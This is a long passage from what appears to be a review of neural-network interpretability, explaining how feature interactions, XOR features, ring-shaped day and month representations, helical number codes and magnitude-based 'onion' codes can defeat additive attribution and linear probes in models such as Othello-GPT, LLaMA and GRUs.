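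In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the two words as a combination. In another test, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. Additive methods attributed the errors to the word "trolley", which occurs twice. SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

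Kang and colleagues measure an explanation's accuracy by how well it predicts the model's output under random masks. They score this with R², the share of the output's variance that the explanation accounts for. SPEX improved on additive methods by up to about 20%.

The bar cell is a much more extreme case. Over its eight possible images, the best additive formula accounts for 20% of the variance, and the best formula that also includes pairwise interactions accounts for 40%. The other 60% comes from the three-way interaction. Shapley values predict a response of 0 to every image, which gives an R² of −0.6, worse than always predicting the average.

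The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the researchers trained trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and then read the interactions from the trees. The explanations were about 15% to 25% more accurate than an additive fit. Total time fell by less than the number of runs did, by a factor of three to five on two small models.

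The same method works on internal components. Butler and colleagues switched off groups of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the effects in later layers. The model answered more questions correctly when the team used interactions to choose which heads to remove than when they used additive scores.

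Thies and colleagues also fit decision trees, but extract the interactions with a faster exact formula and, where it helps, correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets, their estimates had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tests on tabular data used tree-based models, which could favour their method, but its errors were also lower on neural networks. The correction is mainly useful with fewer than 30 inputs, because its random error grows quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the interacting group.

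Any of these methods can miss an interaction if the masks never trigger it. Suppose the bar cell has 20 positions instead of three and still responds only to a single bar. If each bar has an even chance of staying, as in ProxySPEX, only one mask in about 52,000 leaves exactly one bar. Butler and colleagues set the number of masks according to the input's length, and their largest setting would give 20 positions about 690 masks. The cell would very likely respond to none of them. Thies and colleagues first choose how many inputs remain, with every number equally likely, so about one mask in 21 would leave a single bar. For a bar cell, the way masks are sampled would probably matter more than the choice of trees or codes.

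### When additive scores are enough

Defenders of additive scores can reply that all four zeros are correct. A small change to the grating has no effect, removing one bar has no effect, and the grating produces the same response as a blank. It doesn't follow from any of these results that the bars don't matter. A researcher who wants to know whether one word or one attention head can be removed safely doesn't need to measure interactions, because occlusion or exact patching is enough.

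There are also far more interactions than inputs. Three bars form 7 non-empty groups, and 20 inputs form more than a million. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion groups of five. SPEX avoids searching them all only because it assumes that few are large, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when this assumption is false. They also note that people need time to make sense of the interactions it finds. A complete list of the bar cell's interactions, including the constant, has eight numbers, so it is no shorter than a table of the cell's responses to all eight images.

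A researcher can use additive scores to choose candidates and then remove them in groups, but has to choose some of the groups at random or from a hypothesis about what the unit detects, because bars with a score of zero would never be among the top-scoring candidates.

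## XOR features in Othello-GPT and language models

The smallest interaction involves two yes-or-no properties. Their XOR is true when exactly one of them is true. Even if a layer represents both properties perfectly, a linear probe may be unable to read their XOR. Linear probes failed on a network trained on the board game Othello because the researchers had unknowingly tested for an XOR. In a large language model, however, linear probes could read XORs that the model had no obvious reason to compute.

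### The 75% baseline

Suppose a layer encodes two properties, a and b, by adding one fixed vector to its activations when a is true and another when b is true. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, every linear probe on this layer gives a score of the form

k + pa + qb,

where k, p and q depend on the probe's weights. Reading the XOR from this score is the same problem as reading "exactly one bar" from two pixels. No linear probe can do it, because if either property alone turns a negative score positive, both together do too. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits the original observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

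A probe can still get three of the four combinations right. For example, the score a + b − 0.5 fails only when both properties are true. If the four combinations are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 75%, and a probe has to beat this to show that the layer contains anything beyond a and b. Otherwise the baseline is higher, because the probe can misclassify only the rarest combination.

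A fitted probe often scores well below this ceiling. In balanced data, the average activation vector is the same whether the XOR is true or false, so logistic regression does best by setting every weight to zero and giving each input a probability of 50%. Lee and Kondor embedded two random properties in a 64-dimensional space, where a linear probe reached 50.1% accuracy and a second-degree probe, which can multiply activations, reached 100%. A layer that only adds a and b should therefore give an XOR score anywhere between 50% and 75%.

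One more unit is enough to change this, because

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

This is the formula s − 2g from the small bar network, with the grating unit g in the role of AND.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of Othello moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activation vectors of 512 values. It learned to predict a legal next move from the squares played, such as A4, without being given the board or the rules.

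After training on 20 million random games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then tested whether the network keeps track of the board. For each square, they trained two kinds of probe to predict whether it was black, white or empty. One was linear, and the other was a small network with one layer of rectified units, which can compute an XOR by itself. As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on an Othello-GPT with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong.

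| Layer | Linear probe, random network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, random network | Two-layer probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

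Training the network made little difference to the accuracy of linear probes but greatly improved that of two-layer probes. On the random network, two-layer probes did almost as badly as linear ones, so they weren't computing the board from the move list on their own.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the two-layer probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network therefore used its representation of the board to make predictions. Li and colleagues concluded that this representation appeared to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

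### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy reached 99% by layer 4 (counting from 0) and peaked at 99.6%. Their linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%, and their two-layer probes for the same labels peaked at 98.7%, slightly below the linear probes for "mine" and "yours".

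The two sets of labels differ by an XOR with whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

A disc is black when exactly one of "mine" and "white to move" is true. If the network encodes the owner and the turn along separate directions, a linear probe can't combine them into a colour, but a two-layer probe can.

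The accuracy of the original linear probes fits this explanation. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always outputs "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 47% of the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would therefore be right about 73.5% of the time. Linear probes scored 73.3% on the first layer of the random network, 75.0% at best in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, and 79.6% at best in those of Li and colleagues. These figures are close to the 75% XOR baseline only by coincidence, because they include the empty squares. A probe that identified every empty square and 75% of the disc colours would score about 87% overall.

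Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white makes sense for Othello-GPT's task. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model plays both black and white moves. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" and "your" discs, so a network that uses these labels needs to learn it only once. Some attention heads also attend only to alternate moves, which are those of one player.

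Nanda and colleagues could control the network by adding the new directions to its activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier method, which needed repeated gradient steps. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

Li and colleagues were right that linear probes couldn't read the colour of a piece, but this failure was weak evidence about how the network stores the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious labels for a person looking at the board, and researchers couldn't tell from the first probe's score which other pair of labels would work better.

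Training the linear colour probe on only one player's turns would have given a clue. When black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the probe should succeed on those positions, but it should get nearly every disc wrong when white is to move. Accuracy far below chance in a second context is a strong sign that the label is an XOR of something the network encodes and something that differs between the contexts. The researcher still has to think of splitting the data by turn, but doesn't have to guess the right label in advance.

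There may not always be one right label for a feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and contains a unit equal to the square of their distance. The unit represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's formula, linearly. Lee and colleagues use Othello-GPT to support their rule that every claim about linearity should name the feature.

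Even when a probe reads the board almost perfectly, the network may not always depend on it. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler shortcuts when few squares are left, although changing the board representation still changed its predictions in these positions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a clearer case in a smaller, one-layer version of the network, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from this model about as well as from the first layer of a larger one, but the model did not use that board to choose its moves. A four-layer version with one attention head per layer did use it.

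### Arbitrary XORs in a language model

If networks encoded only the properties they use, linear probes should fail on an XOR of two unrelated properties. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested another researcher's suggestion that a language model that linearly encodes two properties will often linearly encode their XOR too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this was absurd and expected to refute it, but he found that it was right.

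Marks used 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. He ran the statements through the language model LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 activation vector for the final full stop. He trained linear probes on 80% of the vectors and tested them on the other 20%.

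The probes classified the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, far above the 75% baseline. One was "Alice" XOR "not", which is true for plain statements by Alice and negated statements by Bob. The result was the same with the names at the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Some of these XORs are less arbitrary than others. "Not" XOR "true" holds when a plain statement is true or a negated one is false, and in both cases the city is in the country named. A model that judges these statements probably first works out whether the city and country match, then reverses the answer if there is a "not". If so, the match is the basic property and truth is the XOR, which makes this case more like Othello-GPT than like "banana" XOR "true". The results that involve Alice or a banana are the surprising ones.

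One of Marks's controls shows where the information comes from. He subtracted the average vector of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the plain ones. No linear probe could then read "not", but "Alice" XOR "not" remained readable. (The monkey experiment described earlier used a similar control to show nonlinear mixing.) After the subtraction, what remains of "Alice" is the change it makes to the average vector. Call this change d₀ in plain statements and d₁ in negated ones. A probe with weights w can read the XOR if

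w·d₀ > 0 and w·d₁ < 0,

and such weights exist unless d₁ points in exactly the same direction as d₀. If the layer simply added a fixed "Alice" vector, the two would be identical and the probe would fail. The model must therefore encode "Alice" slightly differently when the statement contains "not". With 5,120 values in each vector, a small difference is enough if the other variation between statements doesn't drown it out.

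With that many values, a probe could also have fitted any labels on the 2,400 training statements, so only its accuracy on the test statements is evidence. The test was imperfect too, because some probes for truth in one control scored well below 50%, which should not happen by chance. A random split of a small dataset can give the two parts opposite biases. If most of the training statements that mention India are true, most of those left for the test are false. Marks later ran a version with 10,000 inputs to avoid this problem.

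Linear probes do not always read XORs accurately. When another researcher combined the Alice and Bob labels with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model, probes scored above 90% on each property but at most 75% on the XOR. In a further test on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, XOR probes scored above 75% only in the last layer, at one stage of training.

Othello-GPT also counts against the strongest version of the claim, that every pair of linearly encoded properties has a linearly readable XOR. It encodes whether a piece is "mine" almost perfectly, and it almost certainly encodes whose turn it is, since some of its attention heads select alternate moves. The XOR of these two properties is the piece's colour, which linear probes can barely read in any layer.

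### Useful computation or by-product

Three explanations for the readable XORs remain possible. The model may compute an XOR for a specific use, it may compute many combinations early on in case a later layer can use one, or the XOR may be a side effect of other computations.

Some networks compute XORs because their task requires it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes two-layer transformers trained on Rule 150, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones changes to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. When the researchers applied the model's output step to the activations after the first layer, it gave the right answer 0% of the time, compared with 100% after the second layer. The second layer contained "parity neurons", one of which had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was true and 0.00 when it was false. A linear probe could easily read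 the XOR from a layer like this, for the same reason that it can read a bar cell.

LLaMA seems much less likely to have a use for "Alice" XOR "not". To test whether such XORs arise by chance in any large network, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but probes for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy. Something about the trained weights therefore matters, although random networks can make an XOR readable under other conditions, such as when the input repeats each property many times.

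Interference between useful computations could explain this. Suppose some of a model's attention heads carry information about both a and b. Each head has a limited amount of attention, so it will carry slightly less information about a when b is also present. This would produce the difference between d₀ and d₁ that a probe needs, although nobody has shown that it happens in LLaMA.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) gives a worked example of an XOR arising as a by-product. He trained a one-layer network of rectified units, followed by a linear readout, to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The network had 1,000 units for 4,950 pairs, so it could not give each pair its own unit. Every unit instead took a weighted sum of all the inputs, with each weight roughly 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four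 classes, one for each combination of the two weights. With the other inputs ignored and a constant of 0.05 added before rectification, their outputs are as follows.

| Inputs | A (both weights 0.1) | B1 (0.1, −0.25) | B2 (−0.25, 0.1) | C (both −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

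The trained readout for AND is close to 4(A + C − B1 − B2), which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. But the four columns are linearly independent, so a different set of weights can produce any other pattern. For XOR the weights are

(20/3)·B1 + (20/3)·B2 − (40/3)·C,

which give 0, 1, 1 and 0. The network learned to compute AND, and XOR became readable without any further training. The other inputs add noise to all of these readouts, and Newgas estimates that its variance grows with the square of the number of active inputs and shrinks in proportion to the number of units.

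This supports the by-product explanation but doesn't establish it for language models. The explanation also assumes that the model has a use for some nonlinear combination of the two properties. A model has good reason to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", but less reason to combine "Alice" with "not". Marks leaned towards a version in which a probe adds up weak signals from many other features that happen to correlate with the combination, though he found it surprising that such signals would give nearly perfect accuracy.

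Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect a combination that the network had no opportunity to compute, namely whether the subject of one sentence agreed in number with the verb of another. Agreement (both singular or both plural) is the negation of XOR. They trained 30 linear probes on each word in Pythia models, then trained a second probe on the 60 scores. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Depending on the model, it was 0.73 to 0.76 with a linear second probe and 0.90 to 0.96 with one that could multiply two weighted sums. On balanced data, a purely additive score would give 0.5, so the linear probe probably benefited from uneven frequencies or related properties. The experiment didn't test whether agreement is linearly readable inside a model that processes the subject and verb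 together.

Lee and Kondor also give an example of an XOR that a developer might want to monitor. A chatbot makes a mistake when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so "mistake" is true when exactly one of "harmful request" and "refusal" is true. Given one score for the request and one for the response, a linear probe detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.906, and a multiplying probe reached 0.976.

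### When a readable XOR misleads a probe

A linear probe can detect a linearly readable XOR, but the XOR can also make a probe for a simpler property less reliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect a on data where b is always false. In this data, a XOR b is identical to a, so training does not distinguish between them and the probe uses both. When b is true, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so that part of the probe gives the wrong answer.

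The damage depends on how strongly the layer encodes the XOR. Let the two values of a lie at +A and −A along one direction, and those of the XOR at +X and −X along another at right angles to it. The probe that separates the training data by the widest margin has weights in proportion to A and X. Its scores are

±(A² + X²) when b is false, and ±(A² − X²) when b is true.

If A and X are equal, the score is zero when b is true, and the probe does no better than chance. If X is half of A, the score when b is true has the right sign and is 60% as large as in training, so the probe should fail only on inputs with a lot of other variation.

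This may be why real probes generalise better than they would if the features were equally strong. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third most variable directions, while their XOR became visible only among the seventh to tenth. Truth probes he trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Probes trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones, where "true" and "the city and country match" have opposite labels instead of the same one.

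Newgas attributes the difference in strength to the size of the weights a probe needs. In his network, reading a single input takes smaller weights than reading an XOR. With one weight for each class of units, the XOR weights are about 2.4 times as large overall. Most fitting methods penalise large weights, so they tend to favour the single input. He notes that for some mixtures of the four classes, this bias can reverse under a common penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

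Even weak XORs can together make a probe fail. If n unrelated properties are constant in the training data and all change in the test data, the score falls to A² − nX². When the XORs are one-fifth as strong as the property itself, 25 such changes reduce the score to zero. This gradual decline is consistent with the common observation that probes get worse as the test data moves further from the training data, although ordinary correlations between properties can produce the same pattern.

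Varying a property in the training data solves the problem for that property. Once b is true half the time, a XOR b no longer predicts a, and the probe stops using it. Doing this for every property a language model encodes is impossible, and Marks worried that the number of XORs might grow exponentially, since n properties have about 2ⁿ XORs if those of three or more properties count. But by a theorem of Jürgen Forster, if all combinations of n properties can occur, a layer needs roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read all their XORs without error. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B are enough for at most 24 properties. If a model encodes thousands of properties, most of their XORs must therefore be unreadable to linear probes, but the model has far more room for XORs of pairs, which are also the most likely to arise as by-products.

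## Circular features and features stored by magnitude

Unlike an XOR, many properties take more than two values. A network can place these values around a ring or along a curve, or it can store several of them along the same direction at different magnitudes. Both arrangements contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, under which every feature has its own direction. A linear probe can still read a ring easily, but it can fail almost completely on values stored at different magnitudes.

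### Days and months in a ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to exclude groups of simpler features that happen to sit side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

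- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)
- the points form two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

The latitude and longitude of a place might meet the first condition, and a dog's breed might meet the second if each breed has its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it, as with points spread evenly around a circle. Knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other to two values however the axes are turned, and a straight line passes through at most two points of the circle.

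Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close the activations come. They rotated the two coordinates to make them depend on each other as little as possible, then measured the dependence that remained. They also calculated the largest share of points that a narrow band around a straight line can contain.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. These small networks rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An autoencoder needs many dictionary vectors to cover a ring, and they all lie in the same few dimensions. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the result. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years of the 20th century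 15th, and the one for months 28th. In each case, the rebuilt activations formed a ring in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had rings for days and months. The researchers did not know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

They then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the rings. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

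In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the starting day by moving the activation to another day's point on an ideal circle. They replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation vector. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's. The average difference was 2.01 with the plane from the autoencoder, which they had found without using these questions.

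### What a linear probe reads from a ring

If k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the ideal ring has the coordinates

x = cos(2πk/7) and y = sin(2πk/7).

Engels and colleagues located the ring with a "circular probe", which consists of two linear probes, one for x and one for y. Together they identify the day. One coordinate is not enough, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same x.

A single linear probe can also detect any one day. For day m, it uses the weights cos(2πm/7) and sin(2πm/7), and its output is

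cos(2π(k − m)/7).

This is 1 for the day itself, 0.62 for the days on either side, and negative for the other four. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates that day from the rest, just as a straight line can cut any one corner off a heptagon.

A line can also separate consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Of the 128 ways to label seven days yes or no, a linear probe restricted to the plane of the ring can reproduce 44. A probe on the whole layer may reproduce more, because the days usually differ in other dimensions too.

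As in Othello-GPT, a poor choice of label can make the information look incomplete. A linear probe trained to predict the day number k from the ideal ring accounts for only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the ring but are numbered 6 and 0.

The first version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. It started a debate about whether a ring is nonlinear or only multi-dimensional, and Engels and colleagues changed the title. They now describe the ring as linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. In his reply for Anthropic, Chris Olah pointed out that each point on a ring still defines a direction, from the centre through that point. A researcher who probes for a single day will find its direction whether or not the other days form a ring.

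A probe for one day therefore gets the right answer but does not reveal how the days are arranged. The arrangement matters for changing "today" into "tomorrow" by adding a vector. Because the days lie on a ring, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero. Averaging them to find a "one day later" direction gives zero, just as the spike-triggered average of a complex cell is blank.

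### What lies between two days

A model that places the seven days of the week on a ring may represent only those seven points, not a continuous circle. Olah proposed that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence that the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found a shift of this kind in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

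*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times shifted a day's angle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while moving it equally far along a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by more than an hour.

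Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. Part of this pattern came from the output scores for the day names, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those names.

If the days are separate states, seven linear probes can read everything the ring represents. The case for calling the ring irreducible is also weaker. Seven isolated points are reducible under the strict definition, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the inputs and misses the others.

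The result may not extend to properties that vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports smooth changes in a model's output along curves for colour and temperature. (A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or curved surface on which nearby points stand for similar values.)

### Calculating without the ring

The interventions on weekdays and months show that models read the starting day or month from the ring, but not that they find the answer by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

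To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation vector at layer 18 from a month question into an addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. A circular probe found the ring at the name of the starting month in every layer. It did not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

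The sum had circular components at layer 18, but they repeated every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12. The same 28 neurons computed them for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A researcher who had seen only the ring of months would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

### Numbers and character counts on curves

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 also appear in how language models represent plain numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation vector for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and the pairs

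cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With only one value of T, this is a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. To test the fit in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers gave the model an addition problem with one number changed, then inserted the fitted vector for the original number. This raised the original answer's logit by 7.21. Inserting the real activation vector raised it by 8.34, while inserting a polynomial fit of the same size raised it by only 3.09. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, so it is probably not the whole representation.

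The circular components make some properties easier to read. Odd and even numbers alternate on a number line, so no single threshold can separate them. The component with T = 2 is 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, so a linear probe can separate them using only that component.

A probe that ignores a feature's shape can underestimate how much information a model encodes. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe based on sine waves that read numbers almost perfectly from several models' input vectors. The researchers concluded that earlier work had strongly underestimated these representations, though OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern.

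A linear probe can also do so well that nobody suspects the feature lies on a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, and a linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. If all counts up to 150 were equally common, this would mean a typical error of about five characters.

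The count nevertheless lies on a curve that bends through six dimensions. A curve can bend in several dimensions and still advance steadily along one direction, as a helix does, and a linear probe needs only that direction. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions worsened much more at line breaks than elsewhere.

The paper gives two reasons for the curve. Placing 150 counts along a single line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts, while a curve can keep them apart with vectors of similar length. The curve also lets the model compare the current count with the line width by rotation. One attention head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. If both quantities were on single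 lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not show whether they were close.

A linear probe would therefore find the count but not show why it has that shape. A probe can also fail if it is trained on only part of a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that the best probe direction for the mean of a distribution rotates as the mean changes, so a probe needs at least two dimensions to follow it.

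Curved features can have more than one intrinsic dimension. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that several models of about 100 billion parameters represent the positions of objects in the night sky on a sphere. The best models' median error was 12° to 21°.

### Two values in one number

Magnitude can hide information from a linear probe in a way that a ring does not. Suppose a network has to store two values, a and c, each −1 or +1, in a single number:

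h = 10a + c.

| a | c | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −11 |
| −1 | +1 | −9 |
| +1 | −1 | 9 |
| +1 | +1 | 11 |

Thresholding h at zero recovers a, but no threshold recovers c, because the sign of c goes −, +, −, + as h increases. A linear probe for c gets at most three of the four cases right, and a linear regression accounts for only 1% of the variance of c.

The information is all there, and reading it takes two steps. If h is positive, a is +1, otherwise it is −1. Subtracting 10a then leaves c. Two rectified units are enough to do this:

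c = h + 10 − (10/9)·[max(0, h + 9) − max(0, h − 9)].

One rectified unit would not be enough, because a straight line with one bend can cross zero at most twice and the sign of c changes three times. Each further value makes the problem harder. With h = 100a + 10c + e, the sign of e changes seven times.

The network can store a and c without a nonlinear step, because h is a weighted sum of the two, but it needs one to read c from h. If another unit in the layer held a copy of a, a linear probe could subtract 10a from h and read c directly.

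### Onion representations in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of this kind in trained gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single activation vector, the hidden state. Gates control how much of each new token enters the state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible ones, and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, each network received its own previous output as its next input.

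The researchers first looked for a separate subspace, or set of directions, for each position in the sequence. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. If the assignment was right, copying one position's coordinates from another sequence would change only the token at that position in the output. They then tried the same test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

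Neither test worked on the two smallest networks. In these networks, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a different scale. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next. To test this explanation, they replaced the token at position j by changing the hidden state h to

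h + s_j · (E_new − E_old),

where E is a learned vector for each token and s_j is a learned scale for the position. The vector for a token is the same at every position, and only its scale changes. (Each coordinate of the state has its own scale.)

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for probes that had to read the whole sequence from the hidden state at once.

| Size of hidden state | Repeating the sequence | Changing one position's subspace | Changing pairs' subspaces | Changing a token at its scale | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
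|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 2 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 55 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 98 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 |

The last intervention also works on large networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence that the small networks use one is that this intervention worked on them where both linear interventions failed. When the researchers removed most of the intervention's ability to change scale with position, accuracy on the network of size 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

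An ordinary nonlinear probe was hardly better than a linear one on the small networks, perhaps because, as in the one-number example, it has to learn a function that changes sign many times. A probe designed to extract one token at a time decoded 92% of sequences at size 48 and 97% at size 64.

The probe scores appear to count only fully correct sequences, since guessing would already get a single token right 3% of the time. A linear probe may therefore read the first token well but fail on later ones. The GRU reads its next token with a linear output layer. After it produces that token and receives it back as input, it can subtract the token from its state, and the same output layer can read the next one. Each token becomes linearly readable when the GRU has to output it, just as "isolated bar" becomes linearly readable one layer after the pixels.

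Small size alone does not make a network use the onion code. When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs, a linear probe read 89% of sequences at size 64, compared with 1% for GRUs that did. Without this feedback, the network could not remove the tokens one at a time and had to store them in another way. With feedback, the onion code saves space because the network needs only 30 token directions at different scales, instead of about 300 directions for all the combinations of token and position.

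### Magnitude in large transformers

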